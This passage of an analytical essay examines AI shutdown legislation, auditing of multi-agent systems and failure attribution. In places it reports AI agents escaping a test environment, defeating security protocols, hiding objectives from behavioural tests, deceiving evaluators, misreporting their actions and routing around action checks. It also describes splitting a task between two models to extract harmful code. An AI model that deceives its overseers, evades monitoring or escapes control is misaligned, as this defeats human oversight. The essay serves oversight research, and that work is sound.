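The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers have good reason to want this exclusion, because sabotage provoked in a laboratory test should not trigger a government order. But agents can escape from a test, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent gets out. A company could reply that the whole episode was still "other structured testing", which the bill does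 not define. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so he and his staff probably did not write the exclusion with that attack in mind.

California first tried to require a shutdown capability in 2024 with SB 1047, which would also have required outside audits of the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2026 he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose recitals refer to agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security protocols. The proposals it put to experts included a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation regularly verifying that the switch works, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The order did not require companies to install one. Newsom admitted that the term "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you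 talk to", as The Tribune reported in *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

The term has a more definite meaning in the November report. Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and state officials could order a shutdown. According to UA.News, which draws on a report by the Anadolu news agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to lift the order when the danger passed, and the state's emergency services office would then investigate.

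The proposed California power could be used earlier than the federal one, because a threat would be enough. But officials would have to recognise the threat in time, and Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Evidence of an emergent threat could be especially hard to assemble if each company sees only its own agents behaving normally.

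The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Newsom has drafted it and wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America in *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The UK government has rejected a kill-switch amendment.

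Researchers disagree about what these proposals leave out. In a September 2026 study that counted incidents in which there was no usable way to stop the system, Oren Perez finds that the missing element is mostly legal. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, also find legal obstacles, concluding that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. But they criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

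That criticism applies less to H.R. 9917 than to a law that only lets officials give orders, because the bill would require companies to maintain the means of stopping their own technology. It still applies when a company cannot or will not use those means and officials have to find the hardware and cut its power themselves.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What someone examines or stops | Who decides | Are interactions covered? |
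|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | A general-purpose model | The provider evaluates; the Commission can evaluate or restrict | Partly, through the voluntary code |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | One system and its logs; the stop function halts that system | The provider and the people overseeing the system | Yes, in documentation, resilience and monitoring, but with no explicit joint test |
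| EU rules for algorithmic trading | In force | A firm's algorithms and its unexecuted orders | The firm | Partly, through tests for disorderly trading |
| California SB 53 | In force | A developer's risk framework and incident reports | The developer; the Attorney General enforces | No explicit duty |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; key work due in 2027 | The qualifications and independence of auditors | The state | Depends on criteria still to come |
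| White House accord | Voluntary | A company's internal controls | The company, with an external auditor | No enforceable duty |
| H.R. 9917 | Introduced; no vote recorded by October | A costly AI system and access to it | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Only indirectly, through "use patterns" |
| California's November report | Recommendations | Models, through testing and emergency stops | Licensed auditors and state officials | The announced stop power concerns models |

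### Five shared assumptions

Most of these rules assume that there is one identifiable system, that one party is responsible for it, and that its boundary is stable. They also assume that a test can represent how the system is used, and that stopping the system ends its effect. These five assumptions are often reasonable for a single product from a single company, but any of them can fail when several systems cause harm together.

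#### One identifiable system

The rules depend heavily on picking out one system, as their size thresholds show. The AI Act and SB 53 use the number of operations in training, and H.R. 9917 uses computing cost and revenue, all of which are measured for one model or company. But components far below any threshold can produce a joint effect, as the two booksellers' programs did with one multiplication each.

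Lawmakers still have a reason to use thresholds. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the bill aims to make it possible to slow or stop AI that can cause catastrophic harm, and under the bill the Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses. Requiring every owner of a pricing script to maintain a certified kill switch would be expensive and would prevent few catastrophes. The thresholds are therefore sensible for dangerous models, but they make the law poorly suited to catching interactions between small ones.

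Some rules relax the assumption. H.R. 9917 would let a company suspend a "use pattern", which could cover many accounts. If hundreds of agents use the same hosted model, the company could also stop them all by stopping inference, without deciding which agent was at fault. No single company could do this if the agents ran on models from different providers. The trading rules instead require a firm to know which algorithm sent each order. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also includes "traceable identity" among its principles for managing the risks of agents, although this is guidance and not law.

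#### One responsible party

A shutdown order has to be addressed to someone, and in H.R. 9917 that is "the covered entity at issue". SB 1047 would have limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control. The limit was fair, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, but the bill would not have required any single developer to be able to stop a group of AI systems with several owners.

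H.R. 9917 sets a $100 million threshold for economic damage but has no rule for dividing responsibility when different companies' systems cause damage jointly. Suppose agents from two companies together cause $120 million of economic damage, and neither company's agents would have caused any alone. Both companies' technologies exceed the threshold if the Secretary treats each as a cause of the whole loss, but neither does if the Secretary splits the loss equally and attributes $60 million to each.

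The AI Act partly recognises that several companies can contribute to one system. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. The provider must also have written agreements with its component suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. The aim is to prevent responsibility from disappearing along a supply chain. But the arrangement depends on contracts between the companies involved, and the owners of two agents that meet on the open web usually have no contract with each other.

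#### A stable boundary

An audit describes a system at a particular time. Under the AI Act, a provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification, which means an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. Interacting with a new AI system, such as a customer's AI browser, can change how the original system behaves without any modification to it.

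Article 72 partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to keep monitoring the system after the assessment. California's proposed testing at every stage of development and deployment would also help with models that change over time. Newsom's stated reason is that the rules should "move as quickly as technology evolves". More frequent tests of the same model would still miss the effects of a new AI system it interacts with, unless the testers included that system.

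#### A representative test

The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they have defined in advance to suit each system's intended purpose. This works well when the purpose determines what conditions a test should reproduce, as it does for a program that reads X-rays. A tester can infer less from the purpose of a negotiating agent, because the result depends on how the other side negotiates.

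The preamble to the 2014 directive behind the EU's trading rules warns that trading algorithms can overreact to other market events and make prices more volatile. Firms therefore have to test that their algorithms do not contribute to disorderly trading and continue to work in stressed markets. They must also run their systems with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. This message test is easy to specify and repeat, but it only shows whether a system can cope with a heavy load, not how rival algorithms would respond to the firm's orders.

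*Singapore Consensus 2026* addresses interaction between AI systems more directly. It has a separate principle of "multi-agent stability" under testing and deployment, so an organisation that follows it cannot leave interaction solely to whoever is responsible for shutdown. The principle does not bind companies as a statute would.

Testing rules also assume that a test stays inside its environment. The exclusion in H.R. 9917 depends on this, and the incident definition in SB 53 makes a similar exception for a model that deceives its developer in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The experts who advised California had been asked to consider adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the reporting rules. The November report recommends wider reporting within 48 hours, which would make it harder for developers to keep a failed test private.

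#### A stop that ends the effect

Under the trading rules, a firm's kill function cancels its unexecuted orders. It does not undo completed trades or stop other firms' algorithms from reacting to the prices those trades produced. For this reason, the rules for trading venues also include market-wide pauses.

H.R. 9917 also addresses the harm that stopping a system can cause. The Secretary would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure, and could provide for a move to a backup or an earlier version. The California report's requirement to use the least restrictive measure serves a similar purpose. These provisions protect people who depend on the system, but a backup that communicates with the same systems may continue the harmful interaction.

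Even stopping one system completely may take more than one action, because powerful AI runs on multiple computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. Colgan and colleagues note that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. They consider a power cut most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. If a group of agents ran in several companies' data centres, officials would first have to identify all of that hardware, or know which part of it they could leave running.

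## Can auditing each system show what they will do together?

Most audit rules direct an auditor to one AI system at a time. A group of systems can be unsafe even if every system in it passes, however thorough the separate audits are. An auditor who can look beyond the single system can find some of what those audits miss.

### What an auditor can read

Reading the code of ordinary software can show much of what it will do. Anyone who had seen both booksellers' pricing rules could have predicted the spiral with simple arithmetic. For longer programs, an auditor can use a bounded model checker, a tool that searches all runs of a program up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes BMC-Agent, in which language-model agents decide how to apply such a checker and the checker establishes the results. It found confirmed defects in heavily tested code,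 including drivers, the programs that operate hardware devices.

An auditor cannot read a trained model the way they would read ordinary source code, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights. Matching parts of the network to meanings is hard because a network can represent more features than it has neurons (superposition), so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Auditors therefore rely mostly on behavioural tests, in which they give a model tasks and record what it does.

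Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot support some of the claims regulators now care about. A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides such an objective during the test produces the same results as a model without one. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reproduce the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

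They compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. All seven that they discuss in detail include some claims that independent evaluators cannot check with their present access. The comparison rests partly on judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text. They also accept behavioural tests for many narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a skill.

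They propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as results from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. An independent verifier would reproduce a probe result, an experiment that identifies which parts of the network a behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The verifier would work in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights confidential. They consider probes and smaller experiments feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of checks is not yet feasible on the largest models.

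Supporters of behavioural testing can point out that aviation and medical device regulators act on safety arguments that give no certainty. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields know comparatively well how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions of use. The objection they consider strongest is that internal evidence could be just as fragile, since a probe can give reproducible results without measuring what matters for safety. They answer that three kinds of evidence are less likely to mislead than one. This is less reassuring because the three are not fully independent. All of them come from one provider's model, and the verifier would rerun the provider's own code. If the checks prove unreliable, Seth and Sankarapu say, regulators should ask developers for narrower claims.

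Other researchers would limit what a model can do, so that the risk stays bounded even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu see this as a complement to their own approach. It may be the more useful of the two for groups of systems, because even complete knowledge of each model is not enough to show what they will do together. UCB, the pricing algorithm that kept prices near the ceiling when paired with a copy of itself, is a standard published method with no hidden objective. An auditor could read all of it and would still need to know which algorithm the rival uses.

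### Safe permissions that combine into an unsafe one

Permissions are easier to inspect than a model's objectives, but they raise the same problem. Spera (2026) gives a short proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, modelling agents as sets of capabilities with rules for combining them. Under a rule (S, T), a set that contains every capability in S also gains those in T. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the result of applying the rules to A until they add nothing new. A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F, the set of forbidden capabilities.

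Suppose one agent may read customer records (r) and another may send email outside the company (e). The forbidden capability is sending customer records outside the company (x), and the only rule is ({r, e}, {x}). Then

cl({r}) = {r}, cl({e}) = {e}, cl({r, e}) = {r, e, x}.

The two agents are each safe alone but unsafe together, so an auditor who knows only that both passed cannot distinguish this pair from a harmless one. This happens because the rule needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed just one capability, a pair could reach only what one of its members could already reach alone, and two safe agents would always make a safe pair.

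Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The proof is sound, and a reader can check it by hand. Some of the paper's other theorems are false. According to one, added capabilities bring diminishing returns, but in the example the first permission adds one capability and the second adds two.

Spera examined 900 multi-tool runs from two public benchmarks to see how common joint requirements are. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps could be harmless, like issuing an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking. An automated rule identified the joint requirements in one of the benchmarks, and Spera has yet to report results from two further benchmarks. He works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods. The figure is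 therefore a rough sign that joint requirements are common, and doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

The model also assumes that each agent can freely use the other's capabilities. In practice, the customer records have to get from one agent to the other. The rule never applies if the two agents share no channel, but it might if both can edit the same document. An auditor therefore needs a map of the channels as well as a list of permissions.

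### The number of combinations

Auditors could try to solve the problem by testing systems in combination. Twenty systems form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each system is either in a group or out of it, so after subtracting the 20 single systems and the empty group, the number of groups of two or more is

2²⁰ − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555.

If each system exists in two versions and a group contains at most one version of each, the number of possible groups rises to about 3.5 billion. Testing them in several environments multiplies the number of tests again.

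Each group also needs repeated runs. If a group fails in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That makes 57,000 runs for the pairs and about 315 million for all the groups. If each run took one minute and they ran one after another, the pairs would take 40 days and all the groups about 600 years. Running tests in parallel would take less time but just as much computing. A minute may be far too short, since the loop between Ash and Flux lasted at least nine days. Reid and colleagues warn that costs can become prohibitive and that existing methods use simplified simulations, which differ widely from real deployments.

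For permissions, however, an auditor does not have to check every group separately. In Spera's model, adding an agent can never make an unsafe group safe, so the auditor can pool the permissions of all twenty systems and compute a single closure, in time proportional to the size of the rule set. If the closure contains nothing forbidden and the list of rules is complete, all 1,048,555 groups are safe. In a real company, the closure will often contain something forbidden, and the auditor then has to work out which agents can actually combine.

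Testing a large group does not show what smaller groups will do if the behaviour can disappear as the group grows. In the repeated pricing game, for example, n sellers can keep prices high only if δ, the weight they give to the next period's profit, is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 2/3 for three, so if δ is 0.6, two sellers can sustain the monopoly price but three cannot. A tester who saw three sellers compete could not conclude that any two of them would also compete.

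A company with a fixed set of twenty agents has far fewer groups to test. It needs to test the full set and the smaller sets that remain when an agent is unavailable. The larger numbers apply when systems come and go, as in an online marketplace.

### Changes after the audit

Even a complete set of tests would soon be out of date. If each of twenty suppliers updates its system once a quarter, at unrelated times, one of the tested systems changes every four or five days on average. Reid and colleagues add that agents adapt to their shared environment and to one another's strategies, so the group's behaviour can shift even without an update.

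Sometimes an auditor cannot list the components in advance. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that an agent may search for and choose an online service during a task. That service might not have existed when the auditor tested the agent.

Repeating every test after every change would be impractical. The auditor can repeat only the tests whose results relied on something the change affects, but this requires a record of what each result relied on.

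### Certificates that state their assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning provides such a record. An auditor gives each component a contract with two parts: an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G about its own behaviour. The auditor then certifies that G holds whenever A does. For two components, the auditor also checks that

G₁ implies A₂, and G₂ implies A₁.

Although the two guarantees depend on each other, this reasoning is sound if both hold at the start and each component meets its guarantee for one more step whenever the other has met its own so far. Both guarantees then hold at every step, and the auditor never has to run the two components together.

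The misbooked flight to Sydney shows how this can help. The booking agent can guarantee the right ticket only if the request names a departure airport. The chatbot guarantees only that it forwards the traveller's request accurately, which doesn't ensure that the request names one. An auditor could therefore find the fault by comparing two short documents.

Contracts also offer a way around Spera's result, which concerns certificates that call a system safe without conditions. An auditor could certify the agent that reads customer records on the assumption that no agent receiving those records can send email outside the company. The pair in the example violates that assumption, and the comparison would reveal it. But someone has to think of each assumption first, and an auditor who does not know about a shared document will not write a condition about it.

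When one component changes, the auditor only has to check that the new version still meets the old contract. The other certificates remain valid. This makes the method attractive for groups whose members change often.

Writing contracts for language-model agents is difficult because people give them tasks in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain language into a formal planning language with the right meaning in only 24.8–34.2% of cases. The review describes assume-guarantee contracts for groups of language-model agents as an open challenge. It gives its lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of its nine main conclusions, including the one about translation, so the exact figures may change considerably.

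Some researchers check a model's actions instead of proving anything about the model itself. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies a contract to the sequence of an agent's tool calls, so checking compliance doesn't require reading the model's weights. In its refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

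*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent must attach a proof to each tool call showing that the contract continues to hold. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before the call runs. If the proof fails, the call does not run and the agent receives an error message it can act on. The guarantees hold for every agent, since none of the stated assumptions is about the agent. But they depend on a description of what each tool does, so an error in that description could let a harmful call through.

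Agents can also fail to complete tasks safely even when a system checks each action. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. In a group, an agent could also find an unsafe route through another agent's permissions.

### Testing and analysing the whole group

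A joint test is the most direct way to look for emergent behaviour. The tester assembles the agents in the configuration their owners will use and lets them interact over many rounds in a closed environment. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a limited range of actions, then adding more. They also recommend injecting faults, for example by making one agent unavailable or having two tools return contradictory results, to see whether the group contains the problem or amplifies it.

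Long tests produce more text than people can read, so testers often use language models to judge the results. Reid and colleagues warn that a judge may make the same errors as the agents it assesses. A group of agents could then pass because the judge fails to recognise their errors.

A company that owns all the agents can run such a test if it is willing to pay for it. In a federation, no participant can copy the others' agents, so the shared rules would have to require everyone to join tests in a common environment. Without such a rule, a participant can build stand-ins, such as copies of its own agent, but tests against them can overstate or understate the danger. UCB, for example, would look dangerous against its own copy and harmless against most other algorithms. Stand-ins from a single developer may also fail to reproduce collusion or deceptive bargaining, which arise when agents pursue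 the interests of different owners.

Analysts can do a hazard analysis without running the agents. They start with the outcomes to avoid and work back to the interactions that could cause them. Older methods such as fault trees trace accidents to the failure of a part, so they can miss those in which every part works as designed. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried three methods that focus on interactions. Their test case was an imaginary AI developer, based on public documents, that lets coding agents work on its own software.

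One of these methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, begins with a list of unacceptable losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they can give and what feedback they receive. She asks how each command could become unsafe, for instance if an order to stop an agent arrives too late, and describes how that could happen. One hazard in the study is a mismatch between a model's safeguards and its actual capabilities. This could arise if a developer upgraded the model but not the safeguards, even though neither had broken down.

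Another method, which examines a developer's published plans for gaps, produced about 50 findings. The public documents name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. They provide for reviews of individual code changes but not of their combined effect. Carlucci and colleagues stress that developers may have filled these gaps without disclosing it. An outside auditor would need to know about any undisclosed safeguards to tell which ones are actually missing.

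Because the analyst reasons about kinds of interaction, she does not have to work through a million groups. But the results depend on her judgement, and another analyst could produce a different list from the same documents. This exercise also did not estimate how likely any hazard was. Hazard analysis is therefore better for suggesting what to test than for certifying that a group is safe.

Supply-chain audits follow data from one component to the next. Neumann and Singh give the invented example of a company's mental health chatbot. A user writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model responds accordingly. His remark about momentary stress leads to a formal report. To understand why, an auditor has to know what each component received, what it changed and who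 controls it.

Each supplier usually sees only its own components. Access to a model's weights helps auditors examine the model, but the software around it may still be closed. *Data Patching* (2026) finds a similar gap between public institutions that keep records about citizens. Each institution can be found to follow its own standard while nobody examines the lack of a shared standard for records that pass between them. The paper therefore proposes auditing these transfers. For AI systems, this would mean checking the format, meaning and permissions of whatever one system sends to another.

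How much of this an auditor can do depends on the governance tier.

| Method | What the auditor needs | One organisation | Agreed federation | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume-guarantee contracts | A contract for each system and evidence that the system meets it | Available if someone can write the contracts | If the shared rules require them | Only for the organisation's own systems |
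| Joint tests | Working versions of all the systems in one environment | Available, at a cost | If the participants take part | Only with simulated counterparts |
| Hazard analysis of the whole system | An account of controls, feedback and delays | Available | Partly, from shared rules and disclosures | Only for the organisation's side |
| Supply-chain audit | Details and records from each supplier | Available, except for closed outside components | Where contracts or rules require disclosure | Seldom, since strangers usually have no contract |

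Contracts look especially promising for federations, because a company could supply one along with evidence from a trusted auditor without showing competitors its code. In an open environment, an organisation can still check every message and action on its own side, but it has no good reason to rely on a stranger's guarantee.

### What a component audit can still certify

An audit of one system can establish any property of that system that holds however the other systems behave. In Bedau's formula, a limit on a part that applies whatever state its neighbours are in will also apply in any group. A price ceiling enforced by software outside the model is such a limit.

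If an agent has no credentials for the payment system, no message from another agent can make it pay a bill directly, but it could still ask an agent that has them. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, and Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to it because they tend to trust the requests they receive. An audit of the first agent can therefore certify what it can do itself, but not what it can get other agents to do. An auditor of the second agent can check whether it verifies the requester's authority before every sensitive action.

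In a component audit, the auditor can also look for known faults, such as a booking agent that guesses a missing airport or an assistant that obeys instructions in a document that outsiders can edit. Fixing these faults prevents many errors that other agents would otherwise pass on. A clean result means only that the auditor did not find the faults she looked for.

An auditor can also check logging on a single system. She can confirm that each running copy of an agent has its own identity, and that the log links that copy to a responsible person or organisation and records the messages it receives and sends as well as its actions. A practical test is to give the agent a task, then ask someone who did not watch to use only the log to reconstruct what the agent received, did and passed on.

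## How well can a failure be traced to one AI system?

A good log records what each agent received and did, but not which of those events caused the failure. To find that out, an investigator has to change something and see whether the outcome changes. She can alter the activations inside one model, or alter a message or an action in the whole run.

### Inside one network

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing for language models in 2022. Suppose a model completes "The Opera House is in the city of" with "Sydney", and a researcher wants to know where the network holds this fact. She records the activations from a clean run on the original sentence. She then corrupts the input, for example by adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Opera House", which makes "Sydney" much less likely. She repeats the corrupted run but restores one recorded activation, from one layer at one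 word, and measures how much the probability of "Sydney" recovers.

One measure is the restored share,

R = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted),

where p is the probability of "Sydney" in each run. If the probabilities are 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after the restoration, R is 0.75. By repeating the restoration for every layer and word, the researcher gets a map of where the information travels.

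A high R shows that the restored state carries enough information to bring the answer back after this particular corruption, but not that the model needs that state in normal use. To test whether the model needs it, the researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and checks whether the answer disappears. Her choice of corruption and measure can also change which parts of the network look important, as Zhang and Nanda found in 2024.

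The reverse test can mislead because networks often have several routes to the same answer. When a researcher disables one component, a later one may compensate, so the answer hardly changes and she may wrongly conclude that the disabled component did nothing. Restoring one state at a time can also mislead, because an answer that requires two states together may barely recover when only one is restored. Testing pairs would reveal this, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs to test.

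In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used tools of this kind on small open models that judge other agents' failures. They gave the models logs of failed runs and looked for signs of the faulty step in the models' activations. On short logs, Qwen 7B identified the faulty step in 14.3% of cases with the best prompt, while a linear probe on its activations found it in 47.6%. Accuracy rose to 30.2% when the researchers picked out the attention heads (parts that select which earlier text to use) that focused on the faulty step and fed those heads' selection into the heads that produce the answer.

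Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about failures than appears in their answers. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on the benchmark's labelled examples and the prompted model was not. The researchers also used labels to choose the heads. Some of the gain could therefore come from patterns specific to the benchmark, such as where in a log the labelled step usually falls.

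Even a complete map of the judging model would explain only its verdict. Activation tracing stops where a model outputs text, because the next model receives that text as input. A researcher could trace the second model's action back to a phrase in the message, then start again inside the first model to find out why it wrote that phrase. She would need the weights and exact context of both, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

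An investigator tracing a failure that involves two AI systems might find nothing unusual in either. In 2024, Jones and colleagues obtained harmful code from two models by giving the difficult but harmless subtasks to a strong model and the easy malicious ones to a weaker model. A trace of the strong model would have shown ordinary programming.

### Across a run of several agents

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed multi-agent run. The investigator first collects every message, tool call and result, then puts them in order. Clocks on different computers can disagree, so a record of which message each agent was answering is more reliable than timestamps alone.

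She then draws a graph of which events depended on which, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. An arrow should run from one step to another only if the second used something that the first produced. Some methods use a simpler graph. ASCon, a model that Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained to find faulty agents and steps, starts from one that links each step to the next in time. This is easy to build, but it can't show that the fifth agent never saw the second agent's message.

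From the graph, the investigator proposes a decisive error. By the usual definition, this is the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. Let Y(r) be 1 if a run r fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let r_t be the same run with step t corrected and everything after it played out anew. The decisive step of a failed run is then

t* = min { t : Y(r_t) = 0 },

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*. To test a candidate, the investigator restores the state just before the step, substitutes a better action and lets the agents continue.

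The definition depends heavily on what counts as a correction. In the invented example of the Sydney flight, the booking agent could have prevented the wrong ticket by asking for the departure airport. But the chatbot could have asked the contractor the same question earlier. If that counts as a correction, the definition traces the failure to the chatbot, even though it did its job of forwarding the request accurately.

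The problem gets worse if whoever proposes corrections knows the right answer. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), *AgenTracer* labels its failed runs using corrections suggested by a model that has seen the solution. If such a model could write the solution into the first message, the first step would always be decisive. A fair correction has to be something the agent could have done with what it knew.

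Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead attribute a failure to the earliest step at which it becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Under the usual definition, the agent that invented the fact is responsible. A developer could want either answer, depending on whether she plans to improve the first agent or the checker.

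Many methods never carry out the replacement. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) gives the example of AgentLocate, which only reasons from the log about what a correction would have done. For the same study, two language models classified 41 papers on failure analysis. One counted 22 that change the history or state in the middle of a run, and the other, using a stricter criterion, counted 13. The paper argues that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or only accompanied it. For instance, failures to verify a result also appear frequently in runs that succeed.

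### How often the methods find the right step

Most of this work starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best accuracy was 53.5% in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of the short logs, which average nine steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long ones, which average 29. Naming the agent is easier, since an agent may act many times in one run. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 66.7% of the short logs and 82.1% of the long ones. The long-log percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, where one more correct answer would add 3.6 points. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so newer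 models may have seen its labels in training.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 natural failures with full records of what each agent received. Given the correct answer to the original task, an agent that searched these records found the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. When it could also rerun parts of the system, the figures rose to 66.7% and 33.3%. With reruns but without the correct answer, they fell to 60.6% and 27.6%.

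Researchers can label a failure's origin with more certainty by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then injects an error, which produced 12,326 failures with a known origin. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. It found the injected step in 88.5% of cases, averaged across agent frameworks. When trained and tested on TraceElephant's natural failures, the same method found the step where the failure originated in 27.1% of cases.

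| Benchmark | Source of the failures | Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, in 2025 | Natural | Best methods at the time | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs | Natural | Prompting current models (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long logs | Natural | Prompting current models (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Searching full records, with reruns (Chen and colleagues) | 66.7% | 33.3% |
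| TracerTraj | Replays and injected faults | ASCon, a trained model (Jiang and colleagues) | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Injected faults | RecordRoute, a trained ranker (Duan and colleagues) | 85.1% | 88.5% |

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, and the Who&When rows are only roughly comparable, because the test sets differ. ASCon's scores vary widely with the data. Its developers report a step-level score of 63.3% on TracerTraj, the dataset that comes with *AgenTracer*. When Duan and colleagues retrained it for other benchmarks, it scored 77.1% on Who&When Pro, 34.9% on short logs from Who&When and 18.8% on TraceElephant.

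Injected errors may also be easy to find because of their form rather than their content. RecordRoute still located 86.8% of them after Duan and colleagues masked the content words, so an injected step probably differs in form from the text around it. On runs from agent frameworks it had not seen in training, RecordRoute found 49.0% of the faulty steps overall, slightly fewer than the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have found. The results on natural failures are therefore a better guide to what an investigator can expect after a real incident.

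### Missing and unreliable records

Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed, because its logs contain only what the agents produced. Such a log shows that one agent wrote after another, but not whether the second had received the first one's message or only a shortened version.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect by hiding parts of their own records. Accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when information about the system's design and settings was also hidden. Accuracy in identifying the agent fell less, from 66% to 54%, because an agent's role often indicates which part of the work it was responsible for.

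Early errors are hard to find even in a complete log. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs specialist agents, the method found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan may show no ill effects until work much later in the run fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that ordinary software often stops with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently and carry on. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that an error's origin can become hidden as the error passes through several agents and rounds.

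Better logging would reduce this problem considerably. Both the completeness and the source of a record matter. A tool's own record of a call is stronger evidence than the agent's account, because the agent may misreport what it did or falsify a transcript.

### Replays that do not repeat

Language-model agents choose their words partly at random, so a second run may succeed without any correction. One debugging method, DoVer, accepts a repair that works in two of three replays, according to *Repairs for Whom?*. Suppose the unrepaired run would succeed in 40% of replays by luck. A useless repair then passes with probability

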